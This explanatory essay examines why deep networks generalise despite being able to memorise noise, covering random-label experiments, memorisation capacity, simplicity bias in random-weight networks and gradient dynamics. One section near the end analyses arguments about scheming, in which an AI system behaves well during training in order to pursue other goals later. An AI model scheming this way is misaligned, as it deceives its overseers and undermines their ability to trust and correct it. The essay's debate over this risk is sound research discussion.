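Suppose a table has an entry for each of the 16 combinations of four yes/no features, and the entry is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise. To compare the first two features with the last two, we can arrange the table as a grid with a row for each setting of (x₁, x₂) and a column for each setting of (x₃, x₄). The nonzero rows are identical, so multiplying one list of row values by one list of column values reproduces the grid, which means the entanglement between the two halves is zero.

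Now store the same features in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄. The rows stand for (x₁, x₃) and the columns for (x₂, x₄), and each row has its single 1 in a different column. It takes four products of lists to reproduce this grid. In general, any grid is a sum of such products with strengths σᵢ, called singular values, and the entanglement is

−Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = σᵢ²/Σ σⱼ².

Here only the order of the features has changed. The four strengths are equal, so the entanglement is ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible for a grid of this size.

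The network that Alexander and colleagues analyse combines neighbouring features in pairs, then neighbouring pairs, and so on up a tree. They prove that if each layer has width R, the network can closely fit a table only if the entanglement between each branch and the rest of the tree is not much more than ln R. Conversely, low enough entanglement guarantees a good fit. Suppose 64 features form 32 matching pairs. A width of 2 is enough when partners are neighbours, but the width has to be around 2³², or four billion, when every pair has one feature in each half.

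They then show that the network can predict labels accurately if and only if a particular table calculated from the data has low entanglement across these splits. The theorem covers what the network can express but not what training finds, and it applies to an uncommon type of network that multiplies its inputs. But in experiments with ordinary convolutional, recurrent and local-attention networks, accuracy was also higher on data with lower entanglement.

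The criterion suggests that when data is in an unhelpful order, rearranging its features could help. Finding the order with the lowest entanglement would take far too long, so Alexander and colleagues used correlations instead. Their method divides the features into two equal groups with as little correlation between them as possible, then divides each group the same way, and so on until all the features are ordered. Rearranging the features this way substantially improved the accuracy of all three kinds of network, and worked better than an earlier rearrangement method designed for convolutional networks.

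The computability account has trouble explaining this result, because reordering the inputs barely changes how much computation a function takes but does change how well a local network predicts. Physics offers a better explanation, at least for photographs and sound. Cameras and microphones record neighbouring points and moments side by side, so their data already come in an order that suits a local network. But the criterion depends only on which features vary together and where they are stored, so data with no physical origin can satisfy it just as well.

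## Why can a network with these priors still memorise noise?

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that networks have little difficulty fitting data that have no structure. One might expect otherwise if networks work because their priors suit the structure of real data.

### The random-label test

Zhang and colleagues took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, and trained standard networks on the result. One truck might now carry the label "frog" and the next "cat", so nothing about an image helps to predict its label. They then did the same training with the true labels. These are the results for Inception, a convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights:

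| Labels used in training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network trained on random labels got 10% of new images right, no better than guessing, so it had only memorised its training set. Zhang and colleagues did not change the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time.

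They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger version of Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.18% when they added two regularisers meant to discourage memorisation: a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Networks also fitted CIFAR-10's labels when Gaussian noise replaced the images. They started to fit the noise images sooner than photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of cats do. Inception has locality and shared weights built in, yet it fitted noise images that have no local structure to exploit, so these priors do not stop a network from memorising.

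The networks still generalised well from true labels when both regularisers and all other such measures were switched off. So although regularisers help, they can't be the main reason the networks generalise.

The test also undermines the classical guarantees. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard bound for two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

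error on new cases ≤ training error + complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m),

where m is the number of training examples. A network that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound says that the error is at most 0 + 1 + 0.018, or 101.8%, which is true of any classifier.

Tighter mathematics of the same kind would not help. The network, training procedure and images were the same in both rows of the table, so an explanation based only on these must predict the same result for both. Inception's prior is also the same whichever labels it is trained on, so the prior can explain the difference only through how well it matches the labels.

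### A lookup table with 2n + d weights

Hornik and colleagues had already shown that n hidden units are enough to memorise n examples. Zhang and colleagues showed how few weights this takes, using one hidden layer of ReLU units. If each input x is a list of d numbers, their network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0).

The weighted sum a·x places each training example at a point on a line, and for almost any choice of a, no two examples land on the same point. The thresholds b₁, b₂ and so on go between the points, with b₁ before the first. Unit j then outputs zero for every example before its threshold. One can therefore choose the output weights in order, setting each one to correct the network's output for the next example without changing its output for the earlier ones.

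Suppose three examples land at 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1.

- At the first point, only unit 1 is active, so 0.5w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 2.
- At the second, 2 × 1.5 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6.
- At the third, 2 × 2.5 − 6 × 1.5 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

The network has d input weights (a), n thresholds and n output weights, or 2n + d in total. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and 103,072 weights are enough to store all 50,000 labels. (Zhang and colleagues cropped their images to 28 × 28, which would reduce the number to 102,352.) Inception has 16 times as many weights. The network needs so few because its hidden units share one set of input weights. If each had its own, there would be 153.6 million input weights alone.

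This network is effectively a lookup table. Its answer for a new image depends on where the image falls along an arbitrary line, and that position is unrelated to whether the image shows a cat or a truck.

### Effective capacity

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist for one special network. Gradient descent might never reach such weights, or might take far too long. Effective capacity, as Arpit and colleagues define it, includes only the functions that training can reach, so it depends on the whole training procedure, such as 100 passes through the data with SGD at a certain step size. If limited training kept this set of functions small, the classical account might still work.

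The random-label test suggests that the set of functions is enormous. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and each labelling that Inception can fit adds at least one function to the set. Zhang and colleagues tried only a handful, but they picked them at random and Inception fitted them, so it can presumably fit most of the others.

A shorter training run would reach fewer functions and might store less noise, since Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise. But short training can't explain the first row of the table, where Inception trained until it had fitted every true label, using a procedure that could also fit random ones, and still classified 85.75% of new images correctly.

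Arpit and colleagues conclude that a measure of effective capacity is unlikely to explain generalisation if it ignores the data set. Effective capacity includes every function that training could reach on any possible data set, but in practice a network is trained on only one. A network's ability to memorise noise does not show that it also memorises photographs.

### Existence is not selection

The argument from physics also stops here, because Lin and colleagues set training aside. If a fairly small network can compute the functions people want, a large one usually can too. But it can also compute a vast number of functions that agree with the right one on every training example and differ from it elsewhere. The argument doesn't show that training will find the right function rather than one of these.

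The counting behind the "swindle" does not help either, because it compares a network with a table of every possible image, while a network that memorises needs a table of only the training images. For CIFAR-10, the labels contain 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits of information, or about 21 kilobytes. A lookup table for the training set is therefore compact too, so compactness alone does not distinguish the real function from memorisation.

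The argument would be nearly complete if networks were too small to hold the table, but the networks people use are much larger than that. A network that small could fit the training set only by using patterns in it. Given enough examples, classical theory would then guarantee a small generalisation gap, and physics would explain why such a small network could fit real data at all.

A network can have a prior against memorising and still memorise noise, if the prior ranks memorising functions low without excluding them. Almost all random labellings lack a short description. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description even 100 bits shorter than the full list of labels. When the labels are random, a learner that prefers simple functions therefore memorises them, because it finds no simpler function that fits. The random-label test is compatible with such a ranking, but it doesn't show that networks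 have one, or whether it would come from the architecture or the training.

If many memorising functions rank about equally, which one a network learns should depend on chance. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and did this for true labels, random labels and random pixels. With true labels, the networks mostly agreed about new images. With random labels, they agreed on the training images but disagreed more and more about new ones, even as each became more confident. Across these networks, every label was equally likely for a given new image. The networks therefore can't all have been copying the label of the most similar training image using the same measure of similarity, because then they would have agreed.

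However, the networks did not store each label separately. To reach 95% training accuracy on n images, a network had to see each image about a + b/n times. With random labels, a was 34.7 and b was between 72,000 and 78,000, which gives about 59 viewings per image for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000. Getting started therefore seems to take roughly 75,000 extra viewings, shared across the whole training set. That number was nearly the same for true labels and random pixels, so it does not depend on any structure in the images. Attri and Guth do not know why the extra viewings are needed.

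### Storage in language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, applied the same idea to transformers. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens (the units in which language models process text), each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, so a trained model can encode the sequences in fewer bits only if it has memorised information about them.

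The number of stored bits rose with the size of the data set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Later estimates vary with what the model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure coming from experiments with made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 for adapters (small sets of extra weights) on one pretrained model. Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.785 for small transformers learning random labels.

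These figures imply that large language models cannot memorise all their training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. Unlike Inception on CIFAR-10, it has to use shared patterns to fit its training data at all well, though it can still memorise some passages.

To distinguish memorisation from general knowledge in models trained on real text, Morris and colleagues counted only the bits that a model saved beyond what a larger model, trained on much more text, could also save. As the training set grew, this memorisation rose until the model was full and then fell, while predictions on new text improved. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

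A lack of space to memorise can't be the whole explanation for generalisation, since Inception had room for all its labels and generalised anyway. Song and Ye found the same in transformers that learned division modulo a prime number p from half of all possible problems. For p = 113, storing the answers separately would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters by their estimate. Models somewhat larger than this still generalised without memorising first. The models consistently memorised the answers and generalised later only when they were larger still.

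### Why rare cases need memorising

So far, memorisation has looked like a failure that good priors should prevent. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning often requires it. He measures how far a learner has memorised example i by

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the network can learn to identify it from the other cat photographs. A mislabelled photograph that the network has fitted scores near 1. The average of this score over examples and training sets equals the expected generalisation gap. Going by the gaps in the table above, Inception's average score is about 0.14 on true labels and 0.90 on random ones.

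Most classes are mixtures of many subgroups, some of them rare. "Bird", for example, covers many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings. A training set will contain just one example of some of these subgroups. If the other examples don't reveal that example's label, the learner can only memorise it or get it wrong. Memorising it helps if more members of the subgroup appear later, and is nearly useless if the example is an outlier unlike anything seen later. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner does best to memorise both kinds. For the same reason, it does best to memorise some mislabelled examples, as long as a label is more likely to be right than wrong.

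Feldman calculates how much not doing so raises the error for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups, where the ith most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten classes, guessing gets nine in ten of them wrong, so the error rises by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. This is a large increase compared with the best possible error in this case, which is about 15%.

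Memorising an example of a rare bird helps only if the network gives similar birds the same label, so this kind of memorisation also relies on a smoothness prior. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of features.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real photographs. Retraining without each example in turn would have taken too long, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that were not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images.

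That difference is modest, partly because the memorised images include mislabelled ones that don't help the network classify other images. Individual pairs of training and test images provide more direct evidence. They found 1,462 test images, 2.92% of the test set, whose accuracy depended heavily on particular memorised training images of the same class. For 1,298 of these, it depended on a single training image, which usually looked like the test image.

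Becker and colleagues have since tested the theory by suppressing memorisation. They gave each ImageNet photograph a random label from 100,000 possibilities and trained a vision transformer on the true labels only. They used a single extra layer to predict the random labels from the transformer's last hidden layer, without influencing the rest of the network. By the end of training, this layer got about 70% right, but it failed when the transformer's weights were random. This shows that the trained features identify individual photographs, which is not quite the same as the network having stored them.

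Next they penalised the transformer whenever the extra layer succeeded. The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. It did not help on small subsets of ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the network could no longer recognise the rare ones. Feldman's theory would predict this, because memorisation matters most where examples are scarce.

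### Rules and exceptions in one network

One network can therefore both generalise and memorise on the same data. Zhang and colleagues already saw signs of this when they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every label, right or wrong, but their accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. The networks must have used the pattern that remained in the labels while memorising the exceptions.

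A network can even memorise noise in some layers while learning useful features in others. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on entirely random labels but varied each image every time it was shown, by cropping, flipping or recolouring it or blending it with another. The networks still fitted all the random labels. The researchers then discarded the last layers and classified new CIFAR-10 images by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, using the true labels. This classified 76.2% of the images correctly, compared with 12.4% for networks trained without the variations and 40.6% for a network with random weights.

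One explanation is that variations such as flips produce far more images than a network can store one by one, so it has to learn which changes leave an image's identity intact. Only the last layers memorise. The people who chose the variations supplied the useful information, because they knew that a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat.

Networks can keep such information without this help if some of the labels are correct. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly shuffled labels and then classified new images from the activity of an inner layer. In the best case on CIFAR-10, this was more than twice as accurate as the network's own output.

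Language models store memorised material partly in separate components of their weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the components of the weights to which the loss was least sensitive. The models got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but kept their general logical reasoning and could still answer questions from a supplied text. The decline in arithmetic suggests that the models rely on narrow, specialised components for it, even though arithmetic follows rules.

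Many tasks require both generalising and memorising. English verbs follow a rule ("jump" becomes "jumped"), but speakers have to memorise the exceptions ("go" becomes "went"). *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical version in which a rule determines most labels and the rest are random. The training data does not mark which labels are random. The learner has to apply the rule to new examples and also reproduce the random labels of the examples it was trained on.

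They show that a model with enough spare capacity can both learn the rule and memorise the facts, but there is often a trade-off, because the regularisation that is best for learning the rule can make the model forget some of the facts. In a version of the task built from CIFAR-10, models with fixed features still faced this trade-off. Deep networks, which learn their features, largely avoided it and generalised better while still recalling the facts.

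## Do networks with random weights already favour simple functions?

One can test whether the architecture alone makes simple functions more likely than memorising ones by drawing an untrained network's weights at random many times and counting how often each function f comes up. These frequencies estimate the prior P(f).

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied which yes/no functions of seven bits a network computes when its weights are random. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, enough to compute almost any of the 2¹²⁸ functions. In their largest sample, they drew the weights 10¹⁰ times, and some functions appeared many times. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be about one in seven billion billion.

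When they ranked the functions by how often they appeared, the probability of the function in place r was close to

1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸) = 1/(88.7r).

The most common function therefore accounts for about 1.1% of the draws and the tenth most common for about 0.11%. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it fitted about equally well whether the weights were drawn from a bell curve or a flat distribution. If it also holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample, the most common 10¹⁹ or so of the 3 × 10³⁸ functions share about half of the probability.

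### The exponential bound

The common functions were simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this because of a general bound on maps that turn random inputs into outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper bound, so twenty extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

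The idea comes from feeding random bits to a computer as if they were a program. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million attempts, and a particular 100-bit program about once in 10³⁰. Outputs that have a short program therefore appear far more often than outputs that need a long one. In a network, the random weights correspond to the program. The bound also applies to many other maps that are simple to describe, such as the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into. It proves only that any bias must favour simple outputs, not that a given map is biased, so the sampling was still necessary.

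No program can compute the shortest description in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv compression. They wrote each function's answers to the 128 inputs, taken in numerical order, as a string of zeros and ones. The method reads through the string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary, and a function counts as simple if its dictionary is short.

The prior also gives a guarantee of the kind that classical capacity could not. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If a learner draws at random from the weight settings that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error ε on new cases satisfies

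−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, P(U) averages 2^(−10,000) for random yes/no labels, and the bound on the error is 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. If the labels have enough structure to raise P(U) to 2^(−1,000), which is still tiny, the bound falls to 6.8%. Unlike the capacity bounds that failed the random-label test, this bound differs between true and random labels on the same network. Using an approximation for P(U), Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained fairly tight bounds that followed the real error on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The guarantee assumes a random draw and does not establish whether SGD behaves like one.

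They cite Lin and colleagues for the other half of the explanation, that the functions people want to learn are simple. Their own network generalised badly on random targets, nearly all of which are complex.

### Order and chaos

This argument left open that some other property of the networks might have made them generalise well, because researchers had no good way to change the simplicity bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of their 2023 paper, used a network whose bias they could reduce. It has ten hidden layers of 40 units and uses tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_w/√N, where N is the width of the layer, and varied σ_w from 1 to 8.

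In the ordered regime, where σ_w is below 1, each layer shrinks the differences between inputs, and a very deep network ends up treating all inputs alike. In the chaotic regime, where σ_w is well above 1, small differences grow from layer to layer until two nearly identical inputs get unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues show in their supplement that in the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large σ_w, the outputs for different inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every function of seven bits then has the same prior probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, and the network can do no better than guess on inputs it wasn't trained on. With ten layers the change is gradual and, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, becomes noticeable at about σ_w = 1.5.

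Even at σ_w = 8 the network is far from neutral, since its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That turns out not to be enough. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the probability of getting *some* function of complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α = 1, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. If α = 0.8, a complexity of 100 is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as a complexity of 50. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and rose steeply at σ_w = 8. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only if it is about the right strength.

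They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, from 1,000 random starting points for each target, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 generalised much better. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network learned a more complex one. The difference in accuracy shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on the most complex ones. By the no-free-lunch theorem, both must have the same average accuracy over all possible targets. Complex functions are so numerous that the simplicity-biased network need only do slightly worse than chance on each of them to offset its success on simple ones.

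In another test, they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. For a learner with no bias, the error grew steadily as they raised this limit past the complexity of the target. For the network with σ_w = 1, the limit hardly affected the error, because the network rarely learned complex functions anyway. A prior that only makes complex functions less likely can therefore have much the same effect as one that excludes them.

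### From prior to prediction

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a prediction about trained networks. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is its likelihood. Among networks with no training errors, the probability of function f should then be

P(f | data) ≈ P(f) (1 − ε(f))ᵐ / Σ P(g) (1 − ε(g))ᵐ,

where the sum runs over all functions g. The expected error is the average of ε(f) under these probabilities.

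For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples, so it is as likely to be learned as the true function only if its prior probability is about 850 times as high. Few functions have that much of an advantage over a simple target, but many simpler functions may have it over a complex one, and the network will probably learn one of them.

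There are too many functions to calculate this sum, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. At each level they averaged the likelihoods of the five most accurate functions they could find and multiplied the result by P(K). They compared the resulting predicted distribution of complexities with that of networks trained by a variant of SGD, for three targets and several training-set sizes. They measured the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The ordered and chaotic networks differed from each other by 2.26 on average, but each differed from its own prediction by less than 0.3. Most predictions still differed significantly from the measurements in statistical tests.

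This separates the effects of architecture and data better than the 2018 work did. The likelihood depends only on the target and the number of examples, and the prior depends only on the network and how its weights are drawn. Mingard and colleagues could change the prior by changing σ_w while keeping the layers, data and training method fixed.

But σ_w also determines where training starts, which could itself affect generalisation. ReLU networks help separate this effect from the prior's. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so σ_w has almost no effect on these networks' prior. In the supplement, ReLU networks of all σ_w generalised about equally well when Mingard and colleagues trained them with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, as one would expect if the prior were responsible. With squared error, ReLU networks with large σ_w did worse, although their prior was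 the same. So the starting weights can affect generalisation without changing the prior, at least with some loss functions.

### Which parts of a network create the bias

The chaotic networks show that not every neural network has a useful simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated which components produce it. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs and evaluated them over a grid, so that each network's outputs formed a greyscale picture. They then broke each picture down into waves and calculated the average frequency, which is lower for smoother pictures. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on compression, agreed closely with this.

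| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Keeps it low at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian functions in place of ReLU | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation, which gives each layer's values a standard mean and spread | Lowers it and removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower it at any depth |
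| Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does | Raises it |
| More units per layer | None |

Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions. They can also represent complex ones, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws almost never produce. Width made no difference, which fits a suggestion by Valle Pérez and colleagues that the prior should change little with the number of weights once a network can express every function.

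Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency by adding up sine waves of all frequencies with random strengths. Its pictures look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they call it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

A preference for simple functions can also hurt generalisation. In one task, the network receives a list of whole numbers and has to say whether their sum leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. With a smaller M, the answer flips more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues scaled up the inputs to those functions, and smaller values of M needed more scaling. Others failed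 whatever the scaling. Matching a network's preference to the complexity of the target evidently helps but isn't sufficient.

The same components matter in transformers. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's usual nonlinear function with tanh or sine made them more complex, while replacing it with ReLU made them simpler.

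Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLU, layer normalisation and residual connections became popular because they suit real data, although researchers usually credit them with making training numerically stable. If they are right, engineers created part of the match between networks and the world by keeping the designs that performed well, though physics may still explain why useful functions are simple.

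### How far the small cases reach

One of the journal's reviewers called the seven-bit setting "extremely unrealistic" and never changed their mind. Mingard and colleagues replied that the Ising model is also far simpler than any real magnet, and that their network can overfit in 2⁶⁴ ways, so why it generalises is still a full puzzle. They have a point, but showing that a mechanism works in a small model doesn't establish that it dominates in large ones.

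Mingard and colleagues also tested networks on 128-bit inputs, for which there are 2^(2¹²⁸) functions. Networks with small σ_w learned to copy the first bit, but no network learned a random function. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with larger σ_w again generalised worse, and the difference on MNIST narrowed when the researchers corrupted some of the labels. They couldn't calculate likelihoods for images, so these results agree with the theory but don't test its main prediction. All of these networks were fully connected. The 2018 paper's evidence for convolutional networks comes from the labels that a four-layer network with random weights gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

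Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They do not explain why one good architecture outperforms another, though they expect feature learning during training to be a large part of the answer.

Compressed length is only a rough guide to which functions random networks favour. One function of five bits copies the second-to-last bit, which gives the string 0011 repeated eight times. Another says whether the last two bits are equal, which gives 1001 repeated eight times. Both strings are very regular, and either rule fits in a short sentence. Yet the second function never appeared in 10⁸ random draws of the network with σ_w = 1, and that network didn't generalise very well when trained on half of its inputs. The bound allows this because it only limits how high P(f) can be, but it means a short description is not enough to make a function likely. On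 five-bit parity the network did worse than chance, though with seven bits and 100 of the 128 inputs it generalised well.

### Counting functions and counting goals

The prior also bears on a dispute about counting functions without weighting them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. Almost none of these functions add correctly. If they were all equally likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it generalised.

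Belrose and Pope are criticising an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument, set out in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well in training, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. More of the possible high-scoring systems are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would "prove" that networks always memorise. Both arguments assume that every possibility is equally likely, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

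Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that people once found the looser argument for overfitting just as intuitive, and it was wrong too.

The main reply is that the addition example counts functions when it should count weight settings. Giving every function an equal chance predicts memorisation, but giving every weight setting an equal chance is also a way of counting, and it predicts the behaviour of the seven-bit networks rather well. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes such arguments as holding only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. For generalisation, the measured prior is a strong reason. For goals, we would need to know what share of the weight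 settings that do well in training produce schemers, and that can't be learned from experiments on seven-bit functions. Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count of goals is poor evidence for scheming, but the failure of that argument isn't evidence against scheming either.

The experiments with random weights do offer some separate evidence against scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. The experiments support the claim about networks, but only for the raw inputs of small networks. A cue that looks subtle in a text might make a large difference to the features inside a trained language model.

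Critics also reply that overfitting was a problem until people found ways around it, so its absence today is weak evidence about a problem that nobody has solved yet. Zhang and colleagues' results count against the simplest form of this reply, because their networks generalised with every regulariser switched off. But the work on components gives the reply some support. If researchers settled on ReLU and residual connections partly because other designs generalised worse, then they had to find a good prior.

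## How much of the choice is made by training rather than by the prior?

If we use only a network's prior over functions to predict what it will learn, we have to assume that training picks more or less at random among the weight settings that fit the training data. Gradient descent may instead favour some of these settings over others, and experiments on untrained networks could not detect that.

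### Patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues looked for such preferences early in training. They trained a two-hidden-layer network 100 times for one pass through the data, each time with new random weights and a new order of examples. On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run or wrong in nearly every run. When they replaced the inputs with noise, how often the network got each example right varied about as much as it would if every example had the same chance of being right.

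If a network stores its examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn. Real examples varied in difficulty, so the networks were probably not storing them this way. The result was less clear for real inputs with random labels. Those examples also varied in difficulty by more than chance would explain, which suggests that the networks used some shared patterns even there.

In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They measured the complexity of the learned function by the share of images whose predicted label flips when each pixel changes by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. That share rose sharply once the network began to fit the random labels.

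Regularisers can hinder memorising more than they hinder learning patterns. Arpit and colleagues tried six on CIFAR-10, and dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on images altered to fool the network. With dropout, the network had fitted far fewer random labels by the end of training, while its accuracy on real data fell only slightly. But dropout mostly slows memorisation rather than preventing it, as Zhang and colleagues had shown on ImageNet.

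The amount of data matters too. Adding noise examples lengthened training much more than adding real ones, since each noise example has to be learned separately, while a real one often repeats a known pattern. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) reports a similar separation. As the training set grew, the training time needed to generate good new images stayed about the same, while the time before the model began to reproduce its training images grew in proportion to their number. More data therefore gives a longer period in which one can stop training and get a model that generalises.

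### Why shared patterns come first

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, attribute the order to how gradient descent combines examples. Each example has its own gradient, the direction in which the weights should change to reduce the error on that example. Gradient descent follows the average of these gradients, in which changes that help many examples add up and changes that help only one are diluted.

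They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Ignoring some minus signs that don't affect the result, each example has one feature of its own and one that all the examples share, and every label is 1. The output for example i is wᵢ + w₆, so each example raises its own weight and the shared weight by the same amount. The shared weight therefore grows four times as fast as each example's own weight. If all the weights start at zero, training ends with wᵢ = 0.2 for each training example and w₆ = 0.8. A fifth example, with a new feature of its own plus the shared one, then gets the output 0.8, close to the correct answer of 1.

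If we remove the shared feature, the same model memorises. Each of the four weights grows to 1, and the output for the fifth example is 0. Those weights, with w₆ left at zero, would also have fitted the first data set, but gradient descent reached a different solution there. If we use the median of the four gradients instead of their average, the shared weight goes all the way to 1 on the first data set, and the model learns nothing when the shared feature is removed. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that similar changes to gradient descent reduce memorisation in real networks.

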